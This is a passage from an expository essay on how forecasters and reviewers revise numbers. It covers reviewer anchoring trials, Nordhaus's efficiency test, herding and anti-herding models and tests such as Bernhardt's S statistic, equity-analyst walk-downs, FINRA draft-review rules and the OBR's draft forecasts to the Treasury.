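The reviewers closed the whole gap with the control group on the quality of the evidence, which the graph affected directly. They closed three quarters of the gap on the overall score, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that they revised fully, because with 54 people in each group and scores this widely spread, the standard error of the difference is about 0.29 points. Even if the reviewers had not revised their overall scores at all, the trial would have detected the difference only a little more than half the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores varied more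 than they had planned for. Reviewers with little confidence in their own judgement ended further below the control group than confident ones did, but there were only 13 of them.

Even so, 39 of the 54 reviewers left their overall score unchanged, and the group's scores still ended up close to the control group's. An unchanged estimate is thus poor evidence of anchoring, because the new information may not have justified a change. In a study by Lane and colleagues, a small control group of grant evaluators saw only their own scores again and could revise them, but none did. Revising was also easier for the conference reviewers than it is for most authors, because they did it in private and after an error that was nobody's fault. An author who lowers a forecast from 20% to 10% admits to her reviewers that she was wrong.

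A much larger trial tested whether the first opinion voiced in a discussion anchors the rest. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) covered 1,544 papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half the papers, chosen at random, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the rest. The requests strongly affected who spoke first. When a reviewer opened the discussion, that reviewer's initial score averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

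The conference accepted 21% of the papers whose most favourable reviewer was asked to speak first and 25% of the others. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction to the one hypothesised. The average score hardly changed in either group. The spread of each paper's scores shrank by about a fifth, but the scores converged on the average of the reviewers' initial opinions regardless of who had spoken first.

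The null result covers reviewers who had already read the paper and submitted a score. Stelmakh and colleagues note that these earlier scores may have anchored the reviewers, which would protect them from the first speaker's influence. Reviewers of a draft forecast usually see the author's number before they have one of their own. Convergence also does not show that discussion brought reviewers closer to the truth. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* summarises three experiments with grant panels, in which agreement between panels after discussion was lower than agreement between individual reviewers before it.

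### Nordhaus's test

When forecasters publish several estimates of the same event, their revisions show how they treat their earlier numbers. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test of these revisions, which Boero, Smith and Wallis explain in *Here Is the News*. If a forecast uses all the available information, only news can change it, and news is by definition unpredictable. A forecaster who expects to cut her forecast again in the autumn should cut it now. Successive revisions should therefore be uncorrelated, a property Nordhaus called weak efficiency. Strong efficiency requires that nothing the forecaster knew when she made one forecast helps to predict the next revision. This is harder to test because researchers don't know everything she knew.

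Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's growth four times, at 2.0%, 1.6%, 1.3% and 1.1%. All three revisions are downward. She may be anchored on her previous forecast. If the evidence pointed to 0.7% from the first revision onward, and she moved 30% of the remaining distance toward it each time, she would publish these figures after rounding. But she may also have used all her information perfectly and received bad news three times. If each revision is equally likely to be up or down, three in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time.

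One sequence therefore can't rule out chance, but many together can be strong evidence against it. By chance, about ten of forty independent sequences of this length should run in a single direction, so if 25 did, chance would be a very poor explanation. The sequences do have to be independent, and forty countries whose forecasts all fell in 2009 are close to a single case, because the same financial crisis hit them all.

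In practice, researchers regress each revision on the one before:

revision now = a + b × previous revision + error

An efficient forecaster has b = 0. A forecaster who moves a share λ of the way from her last forecast to what the evidence now supports has b = 1 − λ, so the forecaster who moves 30% of the way has b = 0.7. A forecaster with a negative b tends to reverse her revisions. This happens if each forecast contains a random error of judgement, because a forecast that is too high by mistake this quarter will probably come down in the next. Anchoring can cancel out this effect, so an anchored forecaster who also makes random errors may pass the test.

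Boero and colleagues applied this test to a quarterly Bank of England survey of outside forecasters, mostly London firms. The survey provided up to nine successive forecasts of the same outcome, made between 1996 and 2005. For inflation, the individual revisions taken together were significantly negatively correlated with the revisions just before them, which is the pattern that random errors produce. Two of the eight forecasters with enough data to test separately also showed this pattern, and none showed the opposite. The results for growth forecasts were similar, except that one series of survey averages had a significant positive correlation.

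### Growth forecasts at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth for nearly every country twice a year, starting five years ahead. *Patterns in IMF Growth Forecast Revisions* (Hadzi-Vaskov, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) examines its forecasts for 194 economies published from 1990 to 2019, mostly comparing each autumn's forecast with the previous autumn's. Revisions made several years ahead are small. The largest and most volatile revisions, which are more often downward, come between the autumn before the target year and the autumn of that year.

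The correlation between successive revisions also depends on the horizon. Several years ahead it is negative, so a team that lowers its forecast for a distant year tends to raise it a year later. Close to the target year it turns positive for the advanced economies, for Latin America and the Caribbean, and for the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan as a group, so one cut tends to follow another. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues conclude that the IMF could improve its forecasts by using these patterns.

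Anchoring on the previous forecast would make the correlation positive, so the results for distant years are evidence against it being the main influence there. The positive correlations near the target year are consistent with anchoring, but also with recessions that become apparent in stages. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues suggest that greater confidence or better information might explain them. They also found that revisions moved toward the eventual outcome at every horizon, but anchored forecasters would also revise in the right direction, just not far enough.

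In their summary, they also mention two other correlations that are easy to confuse with Nordhaus's test. Revisions made at the same time for this year and next year are positively correlated, but this shows only that the IMF expects shocks to last. Revisions made this year for one target year have little correlation with revisions made last year for an earlier target year. Neither correlation compares successive revisions of the same forecast, as the test requires.

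### Other reasons for smooth revisions

Revisions that run in one direction could have several causes besides anchoring. Meade and Driver (2023) review a number of them in *Differing behaviours of forecasters of UK GDP growth*. One is that forecasters update at different times, because collecting and digesting information takes time and effort. They cite a finding that only 40% to 50% of forecasters revise their growth forecasts in a given month. Suppose bad news justifies a cut from 2% to 1%, and each month 40% of those who have not yet reacted make the full cut. The group's average goes from 2.0% to 1.6%, then to 1.36% and 1.22%. These averages look like the record of one anchored forecaster, although nobody in the group made a partial revision. Researchers can avoid this confusion by testing individual forecasts, as Boero and colleagues did.

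Caution is another possible cause. Early growth figures are unreliable, so a forecaster should respond to them only in part. If she gives them the right weight, her next revision is as likely to go up as down, and caution alone will not make her fail the test. But after a lasting change, such as a permanent slowdown in productivity, even forecasters who reason well will revise down several times before they can tell it from a bad year. Over enough episodes, false alarms would offset these runs of downward revisions, but twenty years of data may contain only one or two lasting changes. Meade and Driver think such caution probably explains much of the failure to adjust, and cite the wage forecasts of the Bank of England's policy committee from 2014 to 2020. They also report research in which forecasts of inflation and unemployment reacted too little to a shock at first and too much later, so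 one forecaster can produce both positive and negative correlations.

Forecasters may also smooth their revisions on purpose. Someone who believes 0.7% after the first bad quarter might publish 1.6% because a cut of 1.3 points would make her last forecast look foolish, or because she fears having to reverse the cut later. Her published record would look like an anchored forecaster's. Anonymity should weaken this motive. The Bank of England published only summaries of its survey, and the individual forecasts in it showed no smoothing, although many of the firms probably published the same figures elsewhere under their own names.

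### Adjusting a model's forecast

Many forecasters start from a statistical model's output and adjust it by judgement, much as a reviewer adjusts the number in a draft. If these adjustments mostly add error, staying close to the draft would be good practice. Franses and Welz (2020) studied this in *Does More Expert Adjustment Associate with Less Accurate Professional Forecasts?*, using monthly forecasts by banks, companies and research institutes. They could not see the models' output, so they inferred the adjustments by assuming that each forecaster runs a model once a year and that all changes in later months are judgement.

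They then tested whether each forecaster's errors were larger in years when the adjustments varied more. Among American forecasters, errors were significantly larger in those years for nine of eleven on growth, ten of eleven on inflation and seven of eleven on unemployment. Across eleven other countries and regions, the pattern held for 66 of 84 forecasters on growth, 40 of 74 on inflation and only 10 of 51 on unemployment. How long an adjustment persisted had little consistent relation to accuracy.

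These results do not show that adjusting made the forecasts worse. In a year like 2009, events lead everyone to revise sharply and also make the early forecasts badly wrong, so large revisions and large errors occur together even if every revision is an improvement. The inferred adjustments are also doubtful, because a forecaster who reruns her model every month will seem to be exercising judgement when she is only entering new data. Finally, the method cannot detect smoothing. If an adjustment keeps a share ρ of its size each month, the correlation between successive revisions is −(1 − ρ)/2, which is negative for any ρ below one, so the model cannot fit a forecaster who cuts 2.0% to 1.6%, then 1.3%, then 1.1%.

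Comparing the model's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the outcome would answer the question directly, but researchers rarely have both forecasts, as Franses and Welz note.

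## Herding and deliberate difference among economists and analysts

Forecasters also watch one another. Clients and employers compare the forecasts of bank economists and brokerage analysts, so a forecaster's pay may depend on how her forecast compares with others as well as on how accurate it is. These incentives can move a published forecast toward the consensus or away from it. Nearly all the evidence about them is indirect.

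### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why a manager might copy another manager's investment and ignore her own private information. The argument applies equally well to forecasters. The paper assumes that some managers have useful information and others have only noise, and that nobody, including the manager herself, knows which kind she is. The labour market judges her by whether her choice turned out well and whether others chose the same. Managers choose in turn, so the second sees what the first did. The paper also assumes that skilled managers' information tends to agree, because they are picking up the same facts, while unskilled managers err in unrelated ways.

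Two managers who make the same mistake may both be skilled and have been misled by the same evidence. That explanation isn't available for a manager who makes a mistake alone. Suppose that half of all managers are skilled, that skilled managers all receive the same signal, which is right 80% of the time, and that unskilled managers do no better than chance. The market's opinion of the second manager then depends on what the first one chose.

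| Second manager's choice | Chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, and the same as the first manager's | 65% |
| Right, but different | 53% |
| Wrong, but the same | 46% |
| Wrong, and different | 13% |

Suppose that the first manager has invested in a project and the second receives a signal that it will fail. As far as she knows, the two signals are equally reliable, so she thinks success and failure equally likely. She can expect the market to put her chance of being skilled at 33% (the average of 53% and 13%) if she follows her own signal, and at 56% if she copies the first manager. If the market realised that she would copy whatever her signal, it would learn nothing from her choice and its estimate would stay at 50%, which is still better for her than 33%.

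Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a later comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that herding does not require skilled managers' errors to be correlated, except in degenerate cases. If the errors are independent, the market has no reason to consider the first manager's choice when it rates the second. In the example, it would put the second manager's chance of being skilled at 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong. But she still wants to appear to have had the signal that turns out to be right, and the first manager's choice helps her guess which one that will be. Suppose everyone thought beforehand that the project had a 60% chance of success. The first manager's good signal and the second's bad one cancel out, which leaves 60%. If the market assumes that her choice reflects her own signal, she can expect it to put her chance of being skilled at 48% on average if she invests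 and 42% if she refuses. Her reputation therefore gives her a reason to invest even if a 60% chance of success is too low to justify the cost.

In 2006, Ottaviani and Sørensen extended this idea to numerical forecasts. Suppose public information points to growth of 2% next year and a forecaster's private information, equally reliable, points to 4%. Her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who think she is honest can work out from a published 3% that her private information pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so she would look better informed if they believed her private information had pointed to 3%. To give that impression, she has to publish 2.5%. Clients who understand this will discount what she publishes, and the forecasts will convey less than the forecasters know.

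### Being right alone

A different incentive can lead forecasters to publish divergent forecasts even when they agree about everything. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, assume that forecasters share all their information, confer with one another and know the true probability of every outcome. The forecasters' customers are either intensive users, who monitor each forecaster's performance closely, or occasional users, who go to whoever did best in the previous period. One spectacular success therefore brings in business even if the forecaster's longer record is poor.

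Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth will be 1% with a probability of 25%, 2% with a probability of 50% and 3% with a probability of 25%. Those who name the right figure share $100,000 of new business. If everyone says 2%, each can expect $500. Anyone who switches to 3% has a one in four chance of winning all of it, worth $25,000 on average. Others will follow until switching no longer pays, when 25 forecasters say 1%, 50 say 2% and 25 say 3%. Each can then expect $1,000, and half of them are publishing a figure that they consider less likely than 2%. The published forecasts have the same distribution as the possible outcomes, as Laster and colleagues prove for their model.

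In a working-paper version from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Bennett, Geoum and Laster explain the same incentive through wages. Firms pay their forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that a correct forecast brings, and those whose pay depends most on publicity deviate most from the consensus. They tested the model on twenty years of commercial forecasts of American output. The consensus outperformed virtually every forecaster, yet many regularly made forecasts far from it. The size of these deviations varied by industry as the model predicts.

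Ottaviani and Sørensen's work separates this kind of contest from concern for reputation and allows forecasters to have private information. A contestant who can win only by being closest will choose a number by weighing the chance that it is right against the number of rivals likely to be near it. Suppose there are very many contestants, errors follow a bell curve, and public and private information have precisions p and q. An honest forecaster gives her private information a weight of q/(p + q). In the contest, the weight c that each forecaster gives it solves:

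p c² + q c − q = 0

When private and public information are equally precise, an honest forecaster gives her private information a weight of 0.5, while a forecaster in a contest gives it about 0.62. The forecaster whose private information points to 4%, and who honestly expects 3%, therefore publishes 3.24% in a contest. If she had the same information but was concerned for her reputation instead, she would have moved toward 2.5%.

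### Testing for shading

When an honest forecaster predicts 3% growth, growth should come in below 3% about as often as above it, whatever others forecast. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) bases a test on this fact. The test sorts forecasts into those above and those below the last consensus each forecaster could have seen. It then calculates the share of the above-consensus forecasts that exceeded the outcome and the share of the below-consensus forecasts that fell short of it. The average of the two shares is a statistic called S.

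If S is close to 0.5, there is no sign of shading. Suppose the consensus is 2% and a forecaster who believes 3% publishes 2.5%. Growth is as likely to be above 3% as below it, so her forecast will be too high less than half the time. Herding therefore lowers S below 0.5. If she had published 3.5% instead, her forecast would have been too high more than half the time, so anti-herding raises S above 0.5.

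Suppose an investigator has 350 forecasts of growth, 200 above the consensus and 150 below it. Of the 200, 130 turned out higher than actual growth, a share of 0.65, and of the 150, 90 turned out lower, a share of 0.60. The statistic S is the average of the two shares, 0.625. If all the forecasters were honest and their errors independent, the standard error of S would be a quarter of the square root of (1/200 + 1/150), or about 0.027. S is therefore more than four standard errors above 0.5, which is strong evidence that the forecasts lie too far from the consensus. If beliefs follow a bell curve and every forecaster moves away from the consensus by the same amount, an S of 0.625 means a shift of about a third of a standard deviation.

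Averaging the two shares protects the test against unforeseen events. If honest forecasters fail to foresee a slump, perhaps 160 of the 200 forecasts above the consensus will prove too high and only 30 of the 150 below it will prove too low. The shares are then 0.8 and 0.2, but their average, S, is still 0.5. Bernhardt and colleagues also designed the test to allow for analysts who rely on the same information, which makes forecasts bunch together without copying.

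### Equity analysts

Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to analysts' forecasts of company earnings and found that the analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Forecasts can be close together and still be further apart than the analysts' beliefs, so their closeness does not by itself show that analysts copy one another, as Guedj and Bouchaud had concluded it did.

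*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) later reached the opposite conclusion, using mergers between brokerage houses as a natural experiment. When two houses that follow the same company merge, they may need only one of their two analysts, so the number of people forecasting its earnings can fall for reasons largely unrelated to the company. In the study's game-theoretic model, adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts if they want to be near one another and widens it if they want to stand apart. The study found strong evidence of herding at several forecast horizons, most clearly for companies that few analysts covered.

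The link between the number of analysts and the spread of their forecasts makes sense if an analyst cares about her distance from the average. One of three analysts supplies a third of the average, so she can never be very far from it, while one of twenty barely affects it and must move her forecast further toward the others to stay close. Losing an analyst therefore matters most when few cover a company, which fits the stronger result for such companies.

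The two studies may both be right. S measures the total bias in a forecast, including any from overconfidence, while the merger study measures only how analysts react to the number of rivals. Analysts who trust their own research too much could publish forecasts too far from the consensus even though their incentives favor staying close to it. One weakness of the merger study is that the spread of forecasts would also rise after a merger without any herding if the merged houses tended to keep the bolder of their two analysts.

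### Economists in calm years and crises

Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences?*, applied the Bernhardt test to economists' forecasts of annual US output growth and inflation. Forecasters tended to exaggerate their differences except at the shortest horizon, where they tended to herd. The test does not measure motives, but this pattern fits the publicity argument. Late in the year, most of the data are in, so a forecast far from the others has little chance of a spectacular success.

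Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012) made the largest cross-country comparison, in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*. They used 226,851 growth forecasts by 1,604 forecasters in 45 countries, from a monthly survey that publishes each forecaster's name and affiliation. They point out that publishing names can strengthen the incentive to stand out or the incentive to herd. A forecaster who has just done careful work may want credit for an unusual number, while one who has not updated her analysis since last month has more reason to stay close to the consensus.

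For forecasts of current-year growth, S was significantly above 0.5 in 20 countries and significantly below it in nine. For next-year growth, the counts were 31 and five. The table gives some of these results.

| Country | S, current year | S, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.428 | 0.419 |
| Argentina | 0.485 | 0.465 |
| Mexico | 0.460 | 0.543 |
| Italy | 0.498 | 0.499 |
| Germany | 0.525 | 0.505 |
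| Australia | 0.545 | 0.661 |
| Indonesia | 0.583 | 0.591 |
| Japan | 0.598 | 0.607 |

Rülke and colleagues summarise this as anti-herding in most industrial economies and herding in a set of emerging ones. The pattern is loose. Forecasters of growth in Indonesia and China also anti-herd, and across the 45 countries S is not significantly related to income per head. A country's history of crises predicts S better. Their index counts how many of six kinds of crisis a country suffers in a year, including banking crises, currency crashes and defaults. In their regressions, S is about 0.57 in calm years and falls by about 0.07 for each kind of crisis, so two at once would bring it to about 0.43, well into the herding range. An ordinary recession had no significant effect.

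Forecasters may well move closer together when the future is harder to predict because, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, a mistake that everyone makes does little harm to any one of them. But a crisis also affects S mechanically. When growth collapses, nearly every earlier forecast proves too high. Almost all the forecasts above the consensus then exceed the outcome, and almost none of those below fall short of it, so S comes out near 0.5 however the forecasters behaved. Signs of anti-herding would fade in such a year even if nobody changed their behaviour. A value well below 0.5 is harder to explain in this way, and Rülke and colleagues found S significantly below 0.5 during the Russian crisis of 1998 and 1999.

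Their standard errors, about 0.01 for most countries, are probably too small. They treat Argentina's 3,306 current-year forecasts as independent, but those forecasts cover only 19 annual outcomes, and forecasters who have read the same news tend to err in the same direction. Honest forecasters could easily produce Argentina's S of 0.485. The finding that forecasters in several rich countries anti-herd is more reliable because it recurs across countries, but it too could have a cause other than strategy.

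### Noise that looks like strategy

Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, worked out how tests for herding would classify forecasters who pay no attention to one another. Suppose that every quarter the evidence supports a growth forecast of 2% and the consensus is also 2%. One forecaster starts from the evidence and adds or subtracts half a point according to a coin toss. Growth will be below her 2.5% forecasts, and above her 1.5% forecasts, more than half the time. Her S is therefore above 0.5, and the Bernhardt test classifies her as anti-herding.

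Other tests count a forecaster as herding if her revisions tend to move toward the consensus. After publishing 2.5%, this forecaster tosses the coin again, and her next forecast will average 2%. Her revision therefore moves toward the consensus on average, and a revision test classifies her as herding. She does the same thing every quarter, so her classification depends only on which test the researcher chooses.

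The two tests can be written as regressions:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − earlier consensus)

next forecast − forecast = a + b × (forecast − earlier consensus)

A negative b means anti-herding in the first regression and herding in the second. If V is the variance of the noise and D is the variance of the gap between an honest forecast and the earlier consensus, Clements's formulas give the same value for both:

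b = −V / (D + V)

Without noise, b is zero. If the noise varies as much as the honest gaps, b is −0.5 in both regressions. The formula applies when the noise in one forecast is independent of the noise in the next and the forecaster otherwise uses her information well.

Noise in this sense includes typing errors, careless guesses and any other difference between forecasters that does not reflect useful private information. Two economists may disagree about long-run growth and let that affect their forecasts for next quarter. They may use different statistical models or give their private information too much weight. They may also differ in which errors they fear more, as when one would rather overestimate inflation than underestimate it. Such differences can lead the tests to find apparent herding or anti-herding even if no forecaster cares about the consensus.

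Clements checked this against the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey, using about 150 forecasters who had each made at least ten forecasts at a given horizon. The revision test classified about 60% of the inflation forecasters as herding. The test based on forecast errors classified about half of them as anti-herding, and S was above 0.5 for more than 80%. These results are hard to reconcile, since they describe the same people. Clements also adapted a test that independent noise should not affect, and on that test the consensus appeared to influence relatively few forecasters. He concluded that the differences between forecasters mostly reflected noise, or private signals about an economy whose true state nobody observes.

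In the Bernhardt test, noise raises S and never lowers it, so it can hide herding or produce false signs of anti-herding, but it cannot produce false signs of herding. The objection therefore does not explain the signs of herding found in the United States at the shortest horizon and in Estonia in every kind of forecast, though these might still come from economists who honestly give their own information too little weight. The more common finding, a value of S above 0.5, has at least two possible explanations, anti-herding and noise, and the size of S does not help to choose between them.

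### Exchange rates

Noise is likely to be especially important where forecasting is hardest. *A Note on Forecasting Emerging Market Exchange Rates* (Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2012) examined 4,765 one-month forecasts of 18 currencies against the dollar. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 75% were too high, and 60% of those below it were too low, so S was 0.68. It was above 0.5 for every currency, ranging from 0.60 for the Chilean peso to 0.76 for the Indian rupee. Pierdzioch and his coauthors suggest that forecasters have to differ from the prediction that the rate will not change, since nobody would pay for that.

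Allayioti and Garratt (2026), in the European Central Bank working paper *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine major currencies against the dollar. The forecasts run to December 2024, and the longest series start in the mid-1990s. Between 40 and 50 people, mostly at investment banks, forecast a typical currency each month. S was above 0.5 for about 77% of forecasters. The regression of errors on distance from the consensus classified about half of the forecasters as anti-herding and fewer than 2% as herding. The paper's text gives 31% and 18%, but those figures do not match its table.

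The revision test again gave the opposite result. It classified 88% of forecasters as herding when Allayioti and Garratt measured distance from the current month's consensus, which the forecasters could not yet have seen, and 46% when they used an earlier one. Under Clements's argument, noisy forecasters would produce this combination of results. The one-month consensus had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as those of a no-change forecast, and nearly every individual also did worse than the no-change forecast. If most predicted movements are wrong, forecasts that depart from the consensus will usually overshoot, whether or not the forecasters want to stand out.

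Allayioti and Garratt lean toward explaining their results as a mixture of noise, real differences of opinion and some deliberate anti-herding. Currency strategists at banks publish forecasts that support their employer's positions and trading recommendations, and a strategist who is right when others are wrong attracts clients. The researchers also tested many measures of uncertainty, from market volatility to geopolitical risk, and found that they mattered little. Crises may make forecasters of economic growth herd, but they do not seem to have the same effect on currency strategists, who are more used to volatility.

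### Forecasters with nobody to impress

To separate incentives from other causes, researchers can study forecasters who have the same task but no clients. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's policy committee. The Fed releases the staff forecasts only after five years, so its economists have little to gain by standing out. The private forecasters answer their survey anonymously, but Gemmi and Valchev present evidence that they submit the same numbers to surveys that publish names. If so, anonymity would not remove the incentives from those other surveys.

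Gemmi and Valchev regress each forecaster's error on two things that she knew when she made the forecast:

outcome − forecast = a + b₁ × (own revision) + b₂ × (last consensus − own last forecast)

If a forecaster uses her information well, neither should predict her error, so both coefficients should be zero. A positive b₂ means she gave too little weight to what she could have learned from the last consensus. A negative b₁ means she overreacted to the rest of her information. For forecasts three quarters ahead, the private forecasters' b₂ was positive for all 15 variables, the pattern a contest should produce. Their b₁ was negative for 13 of them. The Federal Reserve's forecasts showed a different pattern for most variables, as these estimates of b₂ show, with standard errors in brackets.

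| Variable | Private forecasters | Federal Reserve staff |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.75 (0.07) | −0.03 (0.24) |
| Real GDP | 0.57 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.18) |
| Industrial production | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.14) |
| Housing starts | 0.78 (0.05) | 0.01 (0.18) |
| Unemployment | 0.44 (0.11) | −0.10 (0.09) |
| Consumer prices | 0.68 (0.08) | 1.11 (0.39) |

Gemmi and Valchev mention government spending as the only exception among the staff forecasts, but the staff's estimate for consumer prices is also large and significant. For real GDP, the staff's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish clearly from that of the private forecasters. The contrast with private forecasters is strong for the other four variables.

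The comparison does not fully answer Clements, because the Federal Reserve's staff forecasts would also be less noisy than private ones, and noise alone can make b₁ negative and b₂ positive. Many economists produce the Federal Reserve's forecast together, so their individual quirks should partly cancel out before anyone outside the team sees it, whereas a private forecaster's number often reflects one person's judgement.

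Gemmi and Valchev have further evidence that fits strategy better than overconfidence. They repeated the analysis with the latest official figure for each variable in place of the last consensus. For most variables, private forecasters also gave this figure too little weight, but the shortfall was smaller than for the consensus. Forecasters who merely trust their own research too much should neglect both kinds of public information. The private forecasters' greater reluctance to use the consensus suggests that they want to differ from it. In the published version, Gemmi and Valchev (2026) report further tests that also support the strategic explanation.

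They also estimate that, in their model, forecasters' true beliefs differ from one another by 20% to 80% less than the published numbers do. The average of the published numbers is 30% to 100% more precise in the model than the average of the true beliefs would be, because exaggerating puts more private information into the average while individual errors cancel out. As with the Estimize users who could not see one another's forecasts, a practice that makes each forecaster less accurate can make the average more accurate.

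A randomised trial may eventually separate the motives better. Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar (2025) have registered a ZEW experiment on German growth forecasts, *Frictions in Forecasting*, and expect 120 to 150 participants. All of them will see their own previous forecast and the consensus, and some will also learn where they rank among their colleagues. Any extra revision by that second group should therefore mostly be a reaction to rank.

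### Incentives in draft review

An author whose draft is under review faces some of the same incentives, but she will not necessarily herd. If her name is on the report and she expects press coverage, she may prefer a distinctive number to a moderate one. Even if eight reviewers think her 10% forecast is too high, she may keep it because it makes the report worth covering. In the evidence from named and publicised forecasters, published numbers are more often too far from the consensus than too close to it, though noise may account for much of this. A small revision after review could therefore come from a wish to stand out as well as from anchoring on the draft.

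In a questionnaire, Döpke, Fritsche and Waldhof (2017) found that forecasters tended to lean toward the consensus, especially those in public institutions. Public institutions don't sell forecasts to clients who reward a lucky hit, and they may find an error easier to defend if other institutions made it too. Because forecasters reported their own behavior, there was no need to infer strategy from noisy forecasts, but people may not describe their own motives accurately.

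Reviewers also have some reason to exaggerate when their comments will appear under their names beside those of other reviewers, because they may want readers to remember their estimates. Anonymous reviewers gain little by exaggerating. Exaggeration in both directions may do little harm if the author averages the reviewers' estimates, but it does more harm if the author pays particular attention to the most striking comment.

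The timing of rewards also differs from the models. Scharfstein and Stein's managers and Laster and colleagues' forecasters gain or lose when the outcome becomes known, usually within a year or two. An author who estimates the risk of a default within ten years, or of an event that may never happen, will wait much longer to be proved right or wrong. Attention for a bold number and disapproval from reviewers both come around the time of publication. Either can affect her forecast without the restraint of an early outcome. An outsider cannot use the Bernhardt test to tell which did, because its S statistic requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

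## Audience anchoring when the reader has a stake in the number

Disapproval has the most influence when the reader has something to lose from the forecast. In the sovereign default example, the finance ministry is such a reader, because a published 10% probability of default could raise the interest rate its government pays. The same problem arises when governments approve climate reports, or when funders comment on AI reports they have paid for.

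Audience anchoring can be written as a compromise. Suppose the author dislikes being wrong and also dislikes upsetting her readers. If she gives a weight of k to the squared distance from the number they would accept, and 1 − k to the squared distance from her own belief, her best choice is:

published number = (1 − k) × belief + k × acceptable number

If she believes 10%, the ministry would accept 2% and k is one quarter, she publishes 8%.

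A herding author follows the same formula, with the consensus forecast in place of the acceptable number, so herding and audience anchoring can move her forecast in opposite directions. If her own estimate is 10%, other forecasters say 15% and the ministry would like 2%, herding moves her published number above 10% and audience anchoring moves it below. Learning changes her estimate itself, as when the ministry tells her about a loan agreement it has not yet announced.

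Readers can also affect a forecast before they comment on it. Two authors may both believe that the right number is 10%. The first writes 8% in her draft because the ministry will see it, receives no objections and publishes 8%. The second expects the ministry to bargain, so she writes 12%, gives way and publishes 10%. Comparing the drafts with the published numbers would show no change in the first case and a fall of two points in the second, even though only the second author published the number she believed.

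Investigators often compare forecasts whose readers have different stakes. If errors favor what readers want, and do so more when the stakes are higher, a likely explanation is that forecasters are shading their numbers to suit readers. The comparison can mislead if high-stakes cases are harder to forecast for some other reason.

### Companies and the analysts who cover them

Equity analysts learn a good deal from the managers of the companies they cover, and managers can choose which analysts to talk to. Managers generally want a favourable recommendation and, just before they announce results, an earnings forecast low enough to beat.

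American rules let a company check the facts in an analyst's draft report about it, but not the conclusions. Under Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) adopted in 2015, brokerage firms must forbid companies to review research before publication except to verify facts. An analyst may send a company sections of her draft only if they leave out the research summary, the rating and the price target (the share price she expects). She must first give the complete draft to her firm's legal or compliance staff. If she then wants to change the rating or price target, she must justify the change in writing and get their written authorisation. The firm must keep the draft and the final version for three years.

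A manager can correct the number of factories in a draft without seeing the analyst's rating, and he cannot bargain over a rating he has not seen. The authorisation step covers the period after the draft comes back, when the analyst may have learned how the company feels about it. A manager who guesses from the tone that the report is unfavourable might still correct only the mistakes that make his company look worse, which would bias the report in the company's favour even if every correction were accurate.

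The rule's list of items to withhold does not mention earnings forecasts, and analysts also talk to managers when no draft is circulating. The evidence that analysts' relationships with managers affect earnings forecasts is indirect. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examines the claim that analysts start the year too optimistic and then lower their forecasts to a level the company can beat. For a company that ends up earning $1.00 a share, the forecast might be $1.10 early in the year, $1.04 in the summer and $0.98 just before the announcement.

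Ordinary anchoring could explain part of such a sequence. Analysts who began too high and adjusted too slowly would approach $1.00 from above, but they would have no reason to go below it. A final forecast of $0.98 suggests that the company's wish for a target it could beat played a part. However, managers can also use their discretion over accounting to lift reported earnings just past the forecast, in which case the gap comes from the reported earnings rather than from analysts shading their forecasts.

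Richardson and colleagues found that the walk-down was most pronounced when the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement, when a pleasant surprise is worth most to them. The timing is not conclusive, because managers may have innocent reasons for selling after results that beat forecasts.

Ke and Yu (2006) found in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* that analysts whose forecasts went from optimistic to pessimistic before the earnings announcement were more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu infer that analysts please managers to get better information from them. If so, the effect of shading a forecast is hard to separate from the effect of learning more, since the analyst accepts a small bias in return for information that reduces her other errors. The association might also arise because managers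 talk more to analysts they already trust, and those analysts repeat what they hear.

The Bernhardt test would not detect this behaviour, because a bias that lowers every forecast roughly cancels out in S, as an unforeseen slump does.

### The Chancellor's draft forecasts

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, has an unusually large stake in the forecasts of the OBR, the official budget forecaster, because they are the basis for setting taxes and spending. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the only other fiscal institutions that produce their government's official forecasts are the Belgian and Dutch ones. The OBR also judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. The main rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30, and the forecast margin is known as headroom. A fall in headroom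 can force a Chancellor to raise taxes or abandon the rule.

The OBR shows its forecast to the Treasury in stages. Richard Hughes, then its chair, told MPs in July 2025, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the OBR agrees the timetable with the Treasury and other departments and tries to provide enough rounds for the government to see where the forecast is heading. The rounds therefore mainly help ministers plan, though they also give the Treasury a chance to respond.

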